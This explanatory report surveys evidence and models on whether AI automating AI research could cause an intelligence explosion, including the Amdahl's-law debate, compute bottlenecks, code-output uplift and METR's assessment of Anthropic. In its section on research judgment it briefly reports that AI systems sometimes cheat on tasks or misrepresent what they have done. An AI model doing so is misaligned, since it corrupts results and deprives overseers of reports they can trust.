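As of October 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. It is disputed whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would add one success to a very small sample, and it would not show how much of that success came from AI rather than the simulation.

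## Evidence from AI laboratories, where AI speeds up its own development

AI companies run their experiments on chips rather than on patients or animals, so their research has no stage as slow as a clinical trial. A better model can start helping to develop its successor almost as soon as it exists. If this loop grew strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without new chips or staff, which researchers call a software-driven intelligence explosion. But as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a training run can still take three months or more. How far the loop can go depends on how much slow stages like this hold back the rest of the research.

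### A bet against Amdahl's law

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) collected the median estimates. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to these estimates.

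| Milestone | Speedup of AI research once reached | Years to the next milestone without AI | Largest serial share that allows the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does any coding task the best engineer can | 5 | 3.4 | 20% |
| AI does the job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4% |
| AI is vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.4% |
| AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | n/a | 0.05% |

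Without AI, the three steps would take about 117 years. Dividing the length of each step by the speedup at its start gives a total of less than two years. Newman objected that speedups this large require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. AI companies also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and Newman expected the number of such activities to grow as models became more complicated. If activities that AI barely helped made up 1% of the work, they would limit the overall speedup to a factor of about 100.

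The forecasters had anticipated this objection. They argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Amdahl's law leaves out this gain in quality. Newman answered that AI research has too many different activities for progress to be simply speed multiplied by the quality of choices, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would acquire late. The second point is stronger, because if only one experiment in ten is useful, better choices can make up for a good deal of slow work, but only once AI can choose well.

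Commenters also replied that AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person speeds up sequential work too, and that a laboratory with a huge AI workforce could move much of it to whatever activity was slowest. The reply that changed Newman's mind was that the forecasters meant each milestone to cover everything researchers or engineers do to improve AI, including whatever AI is worst at, so an AI that is superhuman at most research but poor at cleaning data has not reached the second milestone.

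Newman agreed that the Amdahl objection had rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones, and no longer expected the law to limit progress after each one. Newman still found the very high speedups hard to believe, and the broader definitions made the milestones look further away. Amdahl's law still has a role before each milestone. If the weakest skill determines when AI reaches a milestone, the tasks that need that skill limit the speedup until then.

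### How much parallel effort research can absorb

A larger AI workforce helps only if the workers can do different useful things at the same time. Most models of AI research assume they can, at least to some extent. The usual measure is r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI did all the research, r above 1 would mean that each doubling in efficiency came sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation.

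Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such estimates leave out *parallelization technology*, the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Doubling a factory's workers and machines at least doubles its output, because the factory can do everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Trammell therefore models progress as depending on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. In this model, a laboratory with a million AI researchers progresses no faster than one with 10,000 if its tools can usefully occupy only 10,000.

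There are then three cases after AI takes over the research:

- The tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows. They never hold it back, and the usual models are right.
- The tools improve more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology as a whole. Progress still explodes, but later.
- The tools improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

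AI research is hard to divide partly because some computations have to wait for others. If a laboratory needs four training runs of three months each, and each depends on lessons from the run before, the work takes a year however many chips the laboratory owns. Chan and colleagues mention ways around this, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training run, but say it is unclear how much these methods can help.

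AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every log and piece of code. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work. The 1,000 agents that reproved Fermat's Last Theorem are an encouraging example, but they followed a known plan, which open research rarely has.

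### A ceiling set by the work that people keep

Trammell asks what happens after AI can do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before, when people still do some tasks. Research capacity is a generalised mean over all tasks, with θ below 0. If γ is the automation share and AI labour becomes unlimited, capacity cannot exceed

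human research staff × (1/(1 − γ))^(1 − 1/θ)

This is Jones's ceiling, except that it uses the share of tasks left to people instead of people's share of the budget. Tadepalli sets θ at about −0.64. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

| Automation share | θ = −0.64 | θ = −1 | θ = minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 4 | 2 |
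| 90% | 370 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 130,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Research capacity also cannot exceed the combined human and AI workforce. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, it can at most double its research, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. If AI takes over more tasks but needs as much computing power for the same work, the same amount of AI labour is divided among more tasks.

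A self-sustaining explosion therefore requires quick improvement in both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, which has to exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for work per chip, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and work per chip was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

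Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for the returns may be too high. It comes from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. At that rate, AI should have taken over about two thirds of the remaining work at Anthropic between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues cite the company's own figures, in which the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, so people lost only about a quarter of the work they had in March. Using this slower rate in Tadepalli's formula lowers the returns to about 1. The comparison is rough, because completing work with only high-level supervision is a stricter test than completing a task half the time, and five months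 is a short period. Still, it suggests that the tasks left to people could matter as much as the cost of running AI.

The model has no term for the computing power that experiments use. Tadepalli names this as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

If more or better researchers could get the same progress out of fewer experiments, a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. The main attempt to measure this, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from its two specifications. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, an explosion looks impossible. Small experiments may reveal little about what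 works in a model thousands of times larger, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better methods might let them extrapolate more.

Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast, so a much larger and faster workforce could plausibly speed it up a great deal. This does not follow if computing power is a bottleneck. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weights and θ is −1. With a tenth of the labour, progress falls to 0.18 of its old rate. With ten times the labour, it rises only 1.8-fold, and with unlimited labour it doubles. If θ is 0, progress falls to 0.32 of its old rate with a tenth of the labour and rises 3.2-fold with ten times the labour. Most people's intuition about the smaller workforce would fit either value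 of θ.

Later calculations have mostly assumed a value for θ. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. This is a geometric mean, where θ is 0 and nothing caps the gain from extra labour. With computing power fixed, a tenfold increase in labour raises progress 3.5-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it 12.6-fold. Tadepalli took a value of −0.64 from an existing economic model of AI automation. In July, METR (2026) published a note on a paper that two of its staff had written with seven other economists. They list shortages of data, training compute, computing power for running AI, and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

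Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Experiments and AI researchers use the same chips, so even a company with plenty of capable AI researchers has to decide how many experiments to give up to run them.

### What eight times as much code is worth

The clearest sign of change inside AI companies is the amount of code they produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

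Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what the figure implies for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If θ is 0, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa found that other values of θ give almost the same answer:

| θ | Speedup of an hour's coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
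|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| −1 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If bottlenecks are strong, researchers move nearly half their week from coding to other work, so they can write eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If bottlenecks are weak, they spend more hours coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa thinks that coding has sped up less than 23-fold and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which puts θ above −1. These assumptions rule out a strict bottleneck, in which every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, because code output could then at most have doubled.

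The close agreement is a coincidence that holds for figures near eight. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The same method gives an uplift of 6.7 if θ is 0 but 3.7 if θ is −1, and the second case requires an hour of coding to be about 550 times as productive as before. So the newer figure is larger, but unless θ is known, it gives a less certain estimate of how much research people are doing.

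These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for the middle of that range and allowing for AI to help less with important code than with trivial code. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a project's schedule. Weighing these doubts, Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers would speed up the company's overall progress by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5.

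### Trials and surveys

Studies of individual people give a much wider range. METR's update of its trial with software developers, which randomly assigns whether they may use AI on each task, estimated uplift at 1.04. But METR (2026) thinks this estimate is probably too low, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would probably have helped most with those tasks.

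Surveys give higher numbers. The median respondent in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied their speed by 3 and the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was weak evidence, partly because it was small and because of how the company framed the questions.

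METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which no one had to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This compares one generation of AI with the next, so the speedup over working without AI should be larger. It also measures only human hours, on a task with a clear score, and the time a script takes to run may matter more to a real project.

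### Why a 26% share does not mean a 1.35-fold speedup

Anthropic's figure for work that AI leads, 26%, looks like the share used in Amdahl's law. If 26% of a project's time shrank to nothing, the project would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

The share is based on staff time, not elapsed time. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Staff time excludes the weeks in which people wait for a training run. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 days of staff work and 60 of waiting. AI that did 26% of the staff work instantly would save about ten days, a speedup of 1.12.

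Because of other omissions, the 26% could instead understate the speedup. It excludes tasks that people lead with AI's help, and Kwa's calculation suggests that this help is large. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would have to go only about 1.5 times as fast to double the overall speed. AI can also take on work that nobody had time for. Amdahl's formula ignores such added work, as Gustafson pointed out. A share of staff time is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the speedup.

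The task list would be more useful, since Newman had proposed tracking how many activities AI speeds up by a factor of 1.1, 1.5 or 2 as a test of the *AI 2027* forecast. Anthropic published only the totals, so readers can't tell whether the other 74% includes a few activities that AI barely affects.

### The pace of one laboratory

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, rather than how AI affects individual research tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.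 The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the contributions of AI and other factors simply add, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold, close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's quite different starting point.

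METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that computing power for experiments may explain a good part of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of 1.46. Allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%, and says this does not depend on the exact formula. The two views may differ less than they seem, because AI's help would be the reason for buying the chips, but they lead to different predictions if chips run short.

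The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. In its private report, it gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

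Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Every forecaster in its November 2026 update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only an even chance of arrival before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, but it is uncertain whether that speedup is nearer 1.1 or 2.9. The forecast also requires the speedup to keep growing. A speedup of 2 lies between the 1.03 to 1.3 that *AI 2027* gave for early 2025 and the 5 it gave for AI that can do any coding task. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup can approach 2 even if half the work gets no faster.

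### Faster code and worse choices

Measures of code written and time saved do not show whether laboratories choose good experiments. Suppose a team can write the code for 60 experiments a month, its chips can run 100, and 10% of experiments are useful. The team gets six useful results a month. If AI writes the code, the team can run 100 experiments and get ten useful results. If AI also chooses the experiments and only 6% are useful, the team is back to six, despite running two thirds more experiments. Once the chips are fully used, the team can get more useful results only by choosing better experiments. If researchers used the time they saved on coding to raise the useful share to 15%, they would get 15 useful results.

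The evidence on AI's research judgment is mixed. Kwa reports that in April 2026 Anthropic described its acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". On TASTE, a test of picking the better of two safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time in August, against an estimated 77% for people. Chan and colleagues cite other studies in which AI predicted better than experts which ideas would work, in at least some situations. They also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, which makes their research results harder to trust. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

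METR's benchmark measure gives some indirect evidence about quality, because it counts finished improvements. If faster coding had led Anthropic to run many more experiments that were much less useful, its models would not have improved faster. Any loss of quality has therefore been smaller than the gain in speed, at least on tasks with clear answers. Work without clear answers is harder to judge, and Newman named it as a possible bottleneck in the original post. If a company cannot tell whether a model has become better at such work, it cannot reliably choose the experiments that would improve the model.
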